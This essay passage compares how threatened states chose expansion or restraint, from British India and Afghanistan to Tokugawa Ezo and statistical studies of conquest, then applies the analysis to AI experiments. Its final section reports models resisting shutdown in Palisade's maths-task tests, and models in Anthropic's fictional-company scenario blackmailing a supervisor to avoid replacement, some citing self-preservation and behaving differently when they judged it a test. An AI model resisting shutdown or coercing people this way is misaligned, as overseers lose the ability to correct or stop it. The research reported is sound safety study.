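Lawrence's opponents wanted a *forward policy*. John Jacob, who commanded on the Sind frontier, proposed in 1856 to garrison Quetta and later to put 20,000 men in Herat, in western Afghanistan. From there they could attack the flank of any army heading for India. Jacob argued that Britain had to hold posts beyond the frontier to keep it where it was.

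In 1868 Sir Henry Rawlinson also proposed a subsidy for Sher Ali and a British mission in Kabul, to prevent Russia from becoming the Afghans' protector against Britain. Sir Bartle Frere wanted British agents in Kabul, Kandahar and Herat to keep Russian influence too far away to start a revolt in India. Lawrence also feared that Russia would encourage unrest in India, but he wanted to keep troops and money there to deal with a revolt. In January 1867, The Spectator's *The Foreign Policy of Sir John Lawrence* described critics who thought a Russian invasion a fantasy but dreaded having a European power next to a discontented India.

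The two sides agreed on what they were protecting and largely on what threatened it, but disagreed about whether holding places outside India would reduce the danger. Lawrence's view matches the case in the earlier cost-benefit model where most of the risk comes from inside the core.

### What changed before 1878

Russia came closer, taking Khoqand in 1875 after Samarkand and Khiva. Norris (1985), in *Anglo-Russian Agreement of 1873*, argues that the loss of these khanates removed the belt of independent states meant to separate the two empires. Even Lawrence wrote after the fall of Khiva that Russia's approach would bring trouble and danger.

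British restraint had also disappointed Sher Ali. In 1873 his envoy asked the British for a written promise of help if Russia attacked. The viceroy, Lord Northbrook, wanted to offer help on condition that Sher Ali followed British advice in foreign affairs, but the government in London refused, and Northbrook had to postpone a decision. The policy of leaving Afghanistan alone as a buffer state gave Sher Ali little reason to rely on Britain.

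After taking office in 1874, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives pressed for British agents in Afghanistan. Northbrook, the viceroy of India, warned that forcing one on the Afghan ruler, Sher Ali, risked "another unnecessary and costly war", and resigned. His replacement, Lytton, soon occupied Quetta. According to a press cutting in an India Office *Scrapbook of newspaper cuttings about Afghanistan*, the occupation deeply offended Sher Ali and perhaps did more than anything else to drive him towards Russia.

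Sher Ali refused to receive a British mission, saying that he could not guarantee its safety and that if he let the British in, he would have no excuse for keeping the Russians out. According to Aslami's *The Second Anglo-Afghan War, or The Return of the Uninvited*, a Russian mission arrived in Kabul against his wishes in July 1878. Lytton then insisted that Sher Ali accept a British one. Afghan officials turned the British mission back at the border, and Britain invaded in November.

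Morrison's *Beyond the 'Great Game'* uses Russian archives to show that Russia sent the mission, and moved troops towards Afghanistan, to put pressure on Britain during a dispute over the Balkans. The Treaty of Berlin settled that dispute in July. The Russians had not planned on a British invasion of Afghanistan, which dismayed them, and they gave Sher Ali no help. This suggests that Russia's hold on Kabul was much weaker than Lytton feared. Morrison blames Britain's troubles on its overly aggressive response.

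Lytton's policy was partly offensive, however. In July 1877 Disraeli told Queen Victoria that if war came, her Indian armies should clear the Russians out of Central Asia and drive them into the Caspian. Lytton wanted Afghan cooperation partly so that such an army could feed itself on the march. The comparison with Lawrence is less exact because by 1878 Russia was nearer, and the British government wanted Afghanistan as a route for attacking Russia as well as a barrier protecting India.

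But invasion was not the only reasonable response to the nearer threat. Lawrence publicly opposed the government's policy in 1878, even though he knew where the Russians were.

### How Afghanistan became an agreed buffer

The invasion at first gave Lytton what he wanted. Sher Ali died early in 1879, and his son signed the Treaty of Gandamak. Under the main terms listed in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Relations*, Britain would control Afghanistan's foreign relations, keep an envoy in Kabul and hold the passes into India. That September, Afghans killed the envoy, his staff and his escort.

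British troops took Kabul again but could not find a government to leave in charge. In 1880 they accepted Abd al-Rahman, a nephew of Sher Ali who had spent years in Russian territory. A new Liberal government in London had rejected the forward policy by then, and the army withdrew in 1881. Britain kept the passes and control of Afghanistan's foreign relations, and paid Abd al-Rahman a subsidy.

This was a compromise between the two policies, in which Britain no longer tried to run Afghanistan but did not leave it alone. Britain had also taken on a responsibility that Lawrence had hoped to avoid, because a power that forbids its rival to deal with a small state has to answer to the rival for that state's actions.

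The British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, had already discussed a neutral zone with Russia in 1869, but the India Office objected that nobody knew exactly where Afghanistan ended. It also wanted an amir who was friendly to India rather than a neutral one. In 1873 Russia accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence, but parts of the northern border remained vague. Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh in 1885, and the two empires came close to war before they agreed to mark the border. In 1893 Britain and Abd al-Rahman agreed on Afghanistan's border with India.

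Even then, British planners found it hard to imagine mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 army memorandum about railways to Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, they would have wasted their money. The memorandum recommended building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

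In the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907, Russia again declared Afghanistan outside its sphere of influence, and Britain promised not to annex it or interfere in its internal affairs. Japan had beaten Russia in 1905, and Britain and Russia were both increasingly worried about Germany, so the agreement may have been as much a result of the reduced danger between them as a cause of it.

The two empires did not consult Afghanistan about the convention. The Afghan ruler, Habibullah, never signed it, but he kept his country neutral throughout the First World War, although Germany and its allies tried to win him over. Efremova (2019) argues in *Small States in Great Power Politics* that a small state between rivals can itself reduce their rivalry, and Habibullah's neutrality is a fair example.

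### Britain and Austria after 1815

Exposure to danger can also explain why one state interferes with its neighbours and another does not. After Napoleon's defeat, Austria and Britain both wanted to keep Europe as it was. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides, so it would already have been in serious danger by the time an aggressor had clearly shown its intentions. It also ruled many peoples who might revolt, and a revolution abroad could encourage one at home.

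The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, based a doctrine on this predicament. In the summary Jervis quotes, every state is sovereign at home, but its mistakes there may disturb its neighbours, so the great powers have a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states in the name of everybody's independence. In 1821 Austrian troops overthrew the new constitutional governments in Naples and Piedmont.

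Britain was an island with a fairly stable government. Small wars on the Continent did not endanger it, foreign revolutions were unlikely to spread there, and it had time to stop an aggressor who had already moved. British leaders rejected the general right to interfere that Metternich claimed, but the dispute was not simply about principle, since the foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, accepted that Austria might have special reasons to act in Naples. Jervis concludes that Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

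Austria was partly responsible for its own exposure in Italy, because a revolution in Naples would have mattered less to it if it had not ruled Milan and Venice. But it did not annex the states it policed, and its troops had left both Naples and Piedmont by 1827.

Britain held back only in Europe. In Asia, it founded a settlement at Singapore in 1819 and went to war with Burma in 1824. Jervis notes that by taking India, Britain gave up some of the safety of being an island, since it then had to treat Russia as a neighbour. Britain had watched events in Naples calmly in 1821, but it invaded Afghanistan in 1839.

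### Tokugawa Japan and Ezo

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, held back from expansion for much longer. Japanese armies had invaded Korea twice in the 1590s and failed to conquer it. The Tokugawa made peace with Korea, and in the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. Dutch and Chinese merchants could still trade at Nagasaki, and three Japanese domains handled relations with Korea, with the Ryukyu Islands and with the Ainu, the indigenous people of Ezo (now Hokkaido).

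The shoguns had reasons and opportunities to expand. Catholic missionaries were reaching Japan from Spanish Manila, and in 1637 officials considered attacking the city. That winter rebels, many of them Christians, rose up at Shimabara in southern Japan, and the plan lapsed. In the 1640s supporters of China's fallen Ming dynasty asked for troops, but the shogunate did not send any.

The shoguns most feared trouble within Japan. Christian converts might obey foreign priests, and lords in western Japan might use trade to buy guns and challenge the government. Conquering Manila would have done little about the lords, but restricting trade and travel addressed both problems. The Tokugawa therefore usually sought safety by reducing contact with the outside world rather than by controlling more of it. An exception came in 1609, when the Satsuma domain conquered the Ryukyu kingdom with the shogun's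 permission.

The Russian advance towards the island of Ezo tested this policy in the late eighteenth century. The Matsumae domain governed only the island's southern tip and ran trading posts further north. Russians had been moving down the Kuril Islands, and in 1792 a Russian envoy, Adam Laxman, landed in Ezo to ask for trade.

Japanese officials and scholars then had an argument much like the British one. Matsudaira Sadanobu, the shogun's chief minister, preferred to leave Ezo undeveloped, as a barrier that would offer an invader nothing. The scholar Honda Toshiaki wanted Japan to settle it before Russia did. In 1799 the shogunate took direct control of eastern Ezo, and in 1807 it took the rest. Russian officers raided Japanese posts on Sakhalin and the Kuril island of Etorofu in 1806 and 1807.

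Ezo was hard to hold. The shogunate ordered domains in northern Japan to garrison it, and of about 100 men who spent the winter of 1807 at Shari, on the north-east coast, 72 died, mostly of disease. In 1813 Japan and Russia settled a dispute over a captured Russian captain, and the danger seemed to recede. The shogunate gave Ezo back to Matsumae in 1821. It took control again in 1855, after Russia had returned to negotiate a border, and the government that replaced the shoguns annexed the island in 1869.

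The Tokugawa shogunate's policy in Ezo supports the argument that a threat to the core can make nearby land worth controlling. The shogunate took little interest in governing most of Ezo for almost two centuries, then changed its mind when Russia approached. Ezo's fisheries were also valuable, but their value does not explain why the shogunate tightened, loosened and again tightened its control as the Russian threat rose and fell.

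The shogunate's restraint counts against the idea that each defensive step leads to the next. Yamagata's line of advantage moved outwards whenever Japan reached it, but the shogunate stopped at Etorofu, did not attack the Russian settlements to the north, and then gave back what it had taken. It may have held back partly because Japan had no ocean-going navy by then. But it did not need a navy to stay in Ezo in 1821, so it chose to withdraw.

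None of this protected the Ainu. Japanese merchants made many of them work in the fisheries under harsh conditions, whichever government was in charge.

### Neutrality instead of control

A state can keep a nearby territory out of a rival's hands without holding it. If the rival can be trusted to stay out too, a neutral territory may protect the state just as well and require no garrison.

In 1955 the Soviet Union gave up the part of Austria its army held in exchange for Austrian neutrality. A German invasion had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens in a war that ended only ten years earlier. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had each occupied part of Austria since 1945. In April Austrian leaders promised Moscow that their country would become permanently neutral, on the Swiss model. The four powers signed a treaty in May, and their troops left by October.

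The Soviet Union got a good deal when it agreed in May 1955 to withdraw from Austria. West Germany joined NATO that month, and western Austria might have followed. Instead, Austria and Switzerland formed a neutral belt between NATO's members in Germany and Italy. Withdrawing also exposed the Soviet Union to little danger, because it still controlled Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which lay between Austria and the Soviet border.

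Soviet leaders accepted neutrality in Austria but not in Hungary, where Soviet forces crushed the government three days after it declared neutrality on 1 November 1956. Austrian neutrality kept half a country out of NATO, whereas Hungarian neutrality would have taken an ally from the Soviet Union and encouraged others to leave. Soviet leaders accepted neutrality in place of control only where they could not expect to have the whole country anyway.

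Switzerland was neutral long before the great powers formally recognised its neutrality in 1815, but neutrality did not stop France from invading in 1798. In 1940 Germany drew up plans to invade, and the Swiss withdrew much of their army into the Alps and prepared the railway tunnels for demolition. They also let Germany and Italy send goods through those tunnels, sold Germany arms and bought its gold. German leaders could get much of what they wanted without fighting, and an invasion might have destroyed the railways that made the country useful.

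Switzerland was also a threatened state that did not expand. It had little prospect of conquering anything from its larger neighbours, but it once had a chance to grow peacefully. In May 1919 about 80 per cent of voters in Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, supported talks on joining Switzerland. The Swiss government did not press the matter. The main drawback for the Swiss was that adding more German-speaking Catholics would have changed the balance within their own country, and many French-speaking and Protestant Swiss opposed it. The victorious Allies also left Vorarlberg in Austria.

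### When buffers last

Rajan Menon and Jack Snyder studied the history of buffer zones in a 2017 article, which Snyder later summarised in Boston Review. They found that a buffer state is more likely to last if it has defensible terrain, a united population, an effective government, a coherent strategy and an army that can hurt an invader. It also helps if the powers on either side are strong in defence but weak in attack, and want compatible things from the buffer. In some cases those powers also signed a formal agreement.

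No successful buffer had all these advantages. Switzerland had mountains, a capable army and strict neutrality. Austria relied more on outsiders, who recognised its neutrality and helped to rebuild it, partly with nearly a billion dollars from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme. Finland stayed neutral during the Cold War without a general agreement like Austria's, because its soldiers had fought hard in the past and neither side had enough to gain by upsetting the arrangement.

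Afghanistan had many of the same advantages by 1907. It was mountainous, its people had twice made a British occupation very expensive, and after 1880 it had a ruler strong enough to keep it united.

Buffers usually failed when the rivalry around them grew so intense that keeping them was no longer worthwhile. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 because its war plan required a quick route into France. Thailand was a stable buffer until 1941, when it lay in the path of Japan's advance towards Indonesian oil. Neutrality protected neither country because the invader was mainly interested in somewhere else.

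The National Interest's *Securing Strategic Buffer Space*, by Sungtae Park, puts more weight on guarantees from a third party. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the great powers met in London and agreed to act against anyone who refused to stop fighting. Belgium had a provisional government that could negotiate and keep order, and Britain later guaranteed its neutrality. Korea had neither advantage in the 1890s. Its court was divided and played China, Japan and Russia against one another, which made all three more suspicious. Japanese, Russian and Korean officials each suggested at some point that the United States should guarantee Korea's neutrality, but the Americans refused. Yamagata's original hope for a neutral Korea was therefore reasonable, but nobody was willing to enforce that neutrality.

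A buffer can also become stronger. In 2017 Menon and Snyder thought Ukraine was a poor candidate for a buffer because it had open terrain, a haphazard army and corrupt politics. Snyder changed his view after the Russian invasion of 2022, because Ukrainians had shown that they would fight and had built a much better army.

### Choice and inability

Restraint is informative only if the state could have expanded. Lawrence could have, since an army from India took the ground he had declined only ten years after his decision. The Soviet Union had troops in Austria, and the shogunate had garrisons in Ezo. The British withdrawal of 1881 is harder to classify, because Britain could take Kabul but had failed to govern it with the resources it was willing to commit. Switzerland's record since 1815 mostly reflects weakness, except in the case of Vorarlberg. Declining powers that pull back because they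 can no longer sustain their commitments also act partly from choice and partly from necessity.

States that chose restraint mostly did so for their own benefit. Lawrence sometimes appealed to honesty and good faith, but his main arguments were about supply lines, money, hostile tribes and revolt in India. An agent that cared only about India could have accepted all of these arguments, but it would have had to abandon them if marching into Afghanistan had become cheap and safe.

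The table compares the cases on six conditions that might explain restraint and includes three cases of expansion for contrast. Its entries are rough judgements. Defensible geography and costly control did not stop Lytton, so they were not enough by themselves to ensure restraint. The clearest difference between Lawrence's situation and Lytton's is how close the Russians were, though British officials disagreed about how much that mattered.

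| Case | Defensible geography | Costly control | Likely retaliation | Credible neutral arrangement | Low threat | Weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British India under Lawrence, 1864–69 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Held back by choice |
| British India under Lytton, 1876–80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No | Expanded |
| Britain in Afghanistan, 1881–1907 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | No | Partly | Held back, by choice and inability |
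| Britain in Europe after 1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held back, mostly by choice |
| Austria in Italy after 1815 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Policed its neighbours |
| Tokugawa Japan before 1799 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Increasingly | Held back, mostly by choice |
| Japan in Ezo, 1799–1821 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No, then yes | Partly | Expanded, then withdrew by choice |
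| Soviet Union in Austria, 1955 | Partly | Partly | Yes, if it sought the whole country | Yes | Partly | No | Withdrew by choice |
| Switzerland since 1815 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At times | Yes | Held back, mostly by inability |

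## Counts of expansion, restraint and state death across many cases

Famous empires and buffer states are a poor sample for judging how insecure states behave. Historians write more about conquests than about insecure states that didn't expand, and Mearsheimer and Jack Snyder built their theories largely on states that had fought for territory.

Suppose 100 states feel threatened and 100 feel safe, and ten in each group expand. Fear then makes no difference to whether a state expands. But someone who studies only the ten threatened states that expanded will find fear before every conquest and may conclude that fear caused the expansion. This is selection bias, and the usual remedy is to count every case of a given kind instead of choosing memorable ones.

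### Conquests that nobody in the capital ordered

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Nicholas Anderson asked how often great powers expanded because their leaders had decided to. He collected 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one of nine great powers took foreign territory by coercion and meant to keep it. He excluded purchases, temporary occupations and claims to empty land.

Anderson calls an expansion inadvertent if people on the periphery planned and carried it out before any senior leader in the capital had authorised it. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22 per cent) were inadvertent, including 20 by Britain and 19 by France.

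Such an expansion has two steps, which Anderson explains as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has different aims and better information. First, an officer far from the capital, who may want glory or a local war, seizes territory, and leaders who cannot watch him may hear of the conquest only when it is over. The leaders then decide whether to keep the territory. The state has already spent resources on taking it, the public may admire the conqueror, and giving the land back may look weak.

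Leaders are more likely to refuse territory that their officers have seized if keeping it could mean a clash with a strong power. In 1873 a French officer, Francis Garnier, seized Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam. French leaders gave it back because they worried about how Germany and Britain would react. When Henri Rivière seized it again about ten years later, French leaders expected little trouble and kept it, which led to a war with China.

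The numbers fit this account. Where the territory had a telegraph station connected to the global network, 8 per cent of expansions were inadvertent, compared with 38 per cent elsewhere. Inadvertent expansions made up 9 per cent of risky acquisitions, such as land next to another great power, and 32 per cent of the rest. Both differences shrank but did not disappear when Anderson allowed for the date, the distance from the capital and several other factors.

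The main weakness is that Anderson counts only successes. He leaves out Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, because it failed, and conquests that a government quietly reversed. He examines five rejected conquests separately, but the data can't show how often leaders turned down territory their agents offered, or how often a great power wanted territory and held back.

Vague orders are also hard to code. Anderson classifies Russia's capture of Chimkent and Tashkent as inadvertent, although ministers had already been considering both conquests. But he suspects he has missed other inadvertent cases, because leaders who lose control of their agents have good reason to hide it.

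### A planner with distant agents

These cases are a problem for any theory that treats a state as a single planner. For example, Anderson's list includes Britain's conquest of Sind in 1843. The government in London did not make that decision, so asking why it wanted Sind does not explain the conquest. The officers on the spot may have feared for India's frontier, but they may also have wanted promotion.

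A planner could expand inadvertently only if it delegated. Bostrom's home-planet agent would send probes to other stars, and a message to even the nearest takes more than four years. If the probes had exactly the planner's goal, they would have no separate goals, but they might still misjudge what would make the home planet safer. If their goals drifted, the planner might acquire territory it had never wanted.

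It might then have good reason to keep that territory. In the earlier cost-benefit model, suppose a planner has a 0.10 risk of losing its core, and each unit of holdings costs 0.12 and provokes 0.01 of new danger. The planner should acquire nothing. But if a subordinate has already acquired one unit, the planner can't recover the 0.12. Keeping the unit halves the original risk to 0.05 and adds 0.01, so the total risk is 0.06 instead of 0.10. The planner therefore has reason to keep the unit even if pride and public opinion don't influence it.

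### Opportunities the United States took and declined

To find out whether threatened states expand more often than safe ones, researchers also have to count the times when states could have expanded and did not. Fareed Zakaria did this for the United States in *From Wealth to Power* (1998). He identified 54 opportunities to expand between 1865 and 1908, including some that leaders only considered, as Anderson notes.

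Zakaria asked which of two theories better predicted what the United States did. Defensive realism, as he describes it, predicts that states expand when they face a threat. His own theory, "state-centred realism", predicts that they expand when their leaders can draw on more of the nation's wealth. The American economy was growing very fast in the 1870s, but Congress and the state governments limited what a president could do with that wealth.

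| Period | Opportunities | Taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1889 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 1889–1908 | 32 | 25 | 78% |

The presidency and the federal bureaucracy grew stronger between the late 1870s and the late 1890s. Zakaria judged that 15 of the 22 earlier decisions fitted his theory, two fitted defensive realism, and five were unclear. He found that the United States tended to pull back when it faced foreign threats.

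This is evidence against the idea that threats alone produce expansion, but it comes from one country that was unusually safe. The 54 opportunities are also not independent tests, because much of the result depends on a single comparison between two periods. The government was stronger in the later period, but by the 1890s the country was also richer and had a modern navy.

The coding also involves judgement. One of the six early expansions was the decision to start building an ocean-going navy, which a defensive realist might call a precaution. FEE, in its 1999 review of *From Wealth to Power*, points out that President James Polk expanded the country enormously in the 1840s with a far weaker government than the one that held back from expansion in the 1880s. The political scientist Amr Sabet, in another review, finds the theory almost circular, because economic growth helped to strengthen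 the government. He also wonders whether Zakaria said little about the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, which established American dominance over Latin America, because it would have supported the defensive realists' case.

### States caught between rivals

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) studies the victims of expansion. It counts a state as dead when that state formally loses control of its foreign policy, for instance because another state annexes or occupies it. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, follows states over two centuries, and nearly half of those that existed in 1816 no longer exist.

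The political scientist Tanisha Fazal expected buffer states to be especially vulnerable. She uses the term for any state between two rivals, whether or not anyone has agreed to keep it neutral. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so even a rival with no other use for the territory may seize it first. This is an instance of the commitment problem that Fearon described, and it resembles Polybius's account of Rome and Messana.

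Fazal used event history analysis, which estimates how various conditions change a state's risk of dying at a given time if it has survived until then. Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others, even after she controlled for power and alliances. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. After 1945, violent state death almost ceased.

"Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation. It does not mean that most buffers died, and some, such as Switzerland, have lasted.

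The finding is the best statistical support for the claim that concern for a core leads states to take territory outside it. But Fazal observed where states were, not why their neighbours attacked them. An army may overrun a buffer on its way to somewhere else, as Germany did with Belgium in 1914. A buffer's two neighbours may also have become rivals because both wanted the land between them, in which case greed could explain the conquest as well as fear could.

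A later book chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), tested this last possibility. It covers "territorial contenders", which include state-like bodies that other governments may not recognise. The chapter found strong support for the buffer effect, but territorial disagreements did not explain why buffers died. Buffers were also more likely to lose wars, which contributed to their deaths. Fear of a rival therefore remains a plausible explanation, although a neighbour that fears no one may also attack a buffer because the buffer is likely to lose.

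State death can also occur without expansion. Fazal's article *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) classes certain occupations, including those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths. The United States wanted to overthrow the governments and left the borders unchanged. Anderson's data exclude temporary occupations, so the same invasion can count as a state death in Fazal's article but not as expansion in Anderson's data.

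### What declining powers did

A great power that is falling behind its rivals has reason to worry about its safety, and might respond by seizing territory while it still can or by cutting its commitments to match its resources. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent counted how often such powers cut back, a policy they call *retrenchment*, and summarised their results in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011).

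"Graceful Decline?", by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, identifies 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in a ranking by share of economic output and stayed there for five years or more. The declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of them, or 61 to 83 per cent. Retrenching states spent less on their armed forces, relied more on allies or gave up risky commitments. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

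MacDonald and Parent later turned the study into a book, *Twilight of the Titans*, with a revised list of 16 declines. The declining power expanded in one case, kept its existing policies in two and retrenched in the rest, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019).

These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that greater insecurity usually leads to expansion, but weaker evidence that retrenchment works. In the 2011 study, six of the 15 states that retrenched recovered their former rank, while none of the three that did not retrench recovered theirs. Even if retrenchment made no difference and every state had a 40 per cent chance of recovering, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that none of those three recovered.

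The historian Philip Zelikow objects mainly to how MacDonald and Parent identify decline. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), he points out that by their measure neither the United States nor China has ever declined. The measure therefore misses the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when tens of millions of Chinese people starved and the government became more aggressive, attacking India and breaking with the Soviet Union. But it also misses the later Cultural Revolution, after which a weakened China sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow would rather count the times when a country's leaders believed it was in decline, and he expects the list would still include many cases of retrenchment.

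Zelikow's criticism matters for preventive action because leaders may attack before any decline shows up in economic rankings. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried about how fast Russian military power was growing. Zelikow thinks fear of German decline helped turn a Balkan crisis into a general war, but that expected decline is not in the data.

Some declining powers may also have retrenched because they lacked the means to do anything else. A state can retrench in one region while it expands in another. Britain and France, both among the book's case studies from the 1870s to the 1920s, took over much of Africa in the same period.

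### Smaller seizures after 1945

Great powers have taken far less territory since the Second World War. Anderson found 254 expansions from 1816 to 1945 and only four from 1946 to 2014: China's conquests of Tibet, the Dachen Islands and the Paracel Islands, and Russia's of Crimea. These counts somewhat exaggerate the fall, because Anderson counts only the United States, Russia and China as great powers after 1945. His series also ends before Russia declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions in 2022.

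In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), the political scientist Dan Altman asked whether conquest had declined or only changed its form. He counted both successful and failed attempts by any state, which removes the main weakness of Anderson's data. He found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them had remained much more common than earlier researchers thought.

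Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a tactic known as a *fait accompli*. These seizures have increasingly involved places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the other side is less likely to fight.

Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College. That is about 1.6 a year, but the number depends greatly on which attempts are counted. The Economist, using his data, reported in 2022 that violent attempts had nearly stopped, after once happening about every year. That count excludes small islands and uninhabited places.

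These small seizures are hard to explain as self-defence, because a nearly empty strip of land seldom makes a country much safer. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the land's economic or ethnic value usually doesn't explain them either. Officers often seize territory to be noticed, hoping for promotion or political office. Anderson cites Altman and Lee's data as suggesting that armed forces may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempts since 1950. In 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari took several islands in Lake Chad from Chad against the president's orders.

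Altman and Lee infer these motives because such seizures are more common where the armed forces have more political power. This pattern fits ambition, but governments dominated by soldiers may also be quicker to see threats.

Researchers disagree about why large conquests declined. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States supported after 1945. Altman doubts this, because a norm against taking territory should have discouraged small seizures too. He thinks states have become more careful to avoid war. Anderson mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, and adds that better communications have largely ended unauthorised conquest by great powers.

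Anarchy alone can't explain the decline in conquest after 1945, because states still had no authority above them and many were very afraid of each other during the Cold War. But counts of conquest leave out spheres of influence like the one the United States built after 1945, so some of the apparent restraint may be a switch to other methods of control.

### Fear, opportunity and motive

None of these researchers could observe motive across a whole set of cases. Anderson often found it difficult to establish who had ordered a conquest, and could not do so for seven of the 258. Establishing why would be harder still, since official reasons are unreliable and motives are often mixed. Researchers therefore treat something they can observe as a sign of insecurity or some other motive.

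| Research | What the researchers observed | What else could explain the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Who authorised a conquest | Agents and leaders may each have acted from fear, greed or pride |
| Zakaria | Foreign threats and the strength of the government | Wealth, a new navy and other changes in the 1890s |
| Fazal | Whether a state lay between two rivals | Military routes, or a weak and tempting target |
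| MacDonald and Parent | A fall in economic rank | Inability to afford expansion |
| Altman and Lee | Small seizures and the political power of the armed forces | Military governments may be more fearful |

Fazal's results suggest that a state is in more danger when it lies between two rivals. But Zakaria's findings on opportunities to expand and MacDonald and Parent's on declining powers suggest that states don't generally expand more as they become less secure. These findings are compatible if fear affects which territory a state wants, while its strength and the likely response from other states largely determine whether it tries to take that territory.

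If so, the many cases of restraint offer only modest reassurance about a powerful agent with a narrow goal. Declining powers held back when they had fewer resources, and states since 1945 have mostly chosen targets unlikely to provoke a war. An agent with ample resources and no one able to resist it would have neither reason for restraint.

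## Experiments on AI systems given narrow tasks

Researchers can test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by repeating a situation hundreds of times with one detail changed. They give the model a task and some tools, then put an obstacle in its way. This is close to rerunning the Russian advance on Tashkent to see whether a general with a different motive would have stopped. In these experiments, the thing to protect is the task rather than a planet or a territory.

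A model might protect its task by resisting interruption, acquiring resources the task does not need, or acting against someone who could interfere later. Researchers have studied resistance to interruption the most, but it is not in itself expansion, because a model could resist interruption without seeking anything further.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

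Palisade had not yet told the models that shutting down mattered more than the maths. When it told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance instead rose under stricter wording, from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording, which may explain the difference.

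A team at Google DeepMind then ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. The team concluded that Gemini had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the team changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority and explain how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It still worked when the team added that a newer model would replace the model being tested.

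The most useful version for identifying motive kept the original, unclear instructions but sent the shutdown order after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that cared only about the maths would no longer have had a reason to resist, whereas one that valued its own survival would have had as much reason as before.

The DeepMind results count against a general survival drive, but they fit instrumental convergence rather well. Being switched off stops a model from finishing its maths, and Bostrom's thesis predicts that it would resist for that reason. Reassuringly, the models got their task from a prompt, and another sentence in the prompt could override it. A goal acquired in training might be harder to override.

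To illustrate how a preference can yield to a request, Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would eat it if left alone, but drops it when asked. Thorstad also thinks that Palisade's results provide little evidence about catastrophes, because Palisade used a single, harmless task and most of the resistance to shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. That last point holds only for the runs in which Palisade asked the models to allow shutdown. Without that request, o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time.

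### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models a stronger reason to resist and a more harmful way to do it. In the best-known scenario, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

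Those rates come from a scenario that Anthropic's researchers built to produce a hard choice. They put the threat, the deadline and the compromising secret in one inbox and left the model few ways other than blackmail to keep its job. In a summary that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints, Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

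Protecting the task does not fully explain the blackmail. In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them that their replacement would have exactly the same priorities. An agent that cared only about its work should have been content to hand over to a successor that would do it better, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, which is a reason a guardian of one domain might also have. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical.

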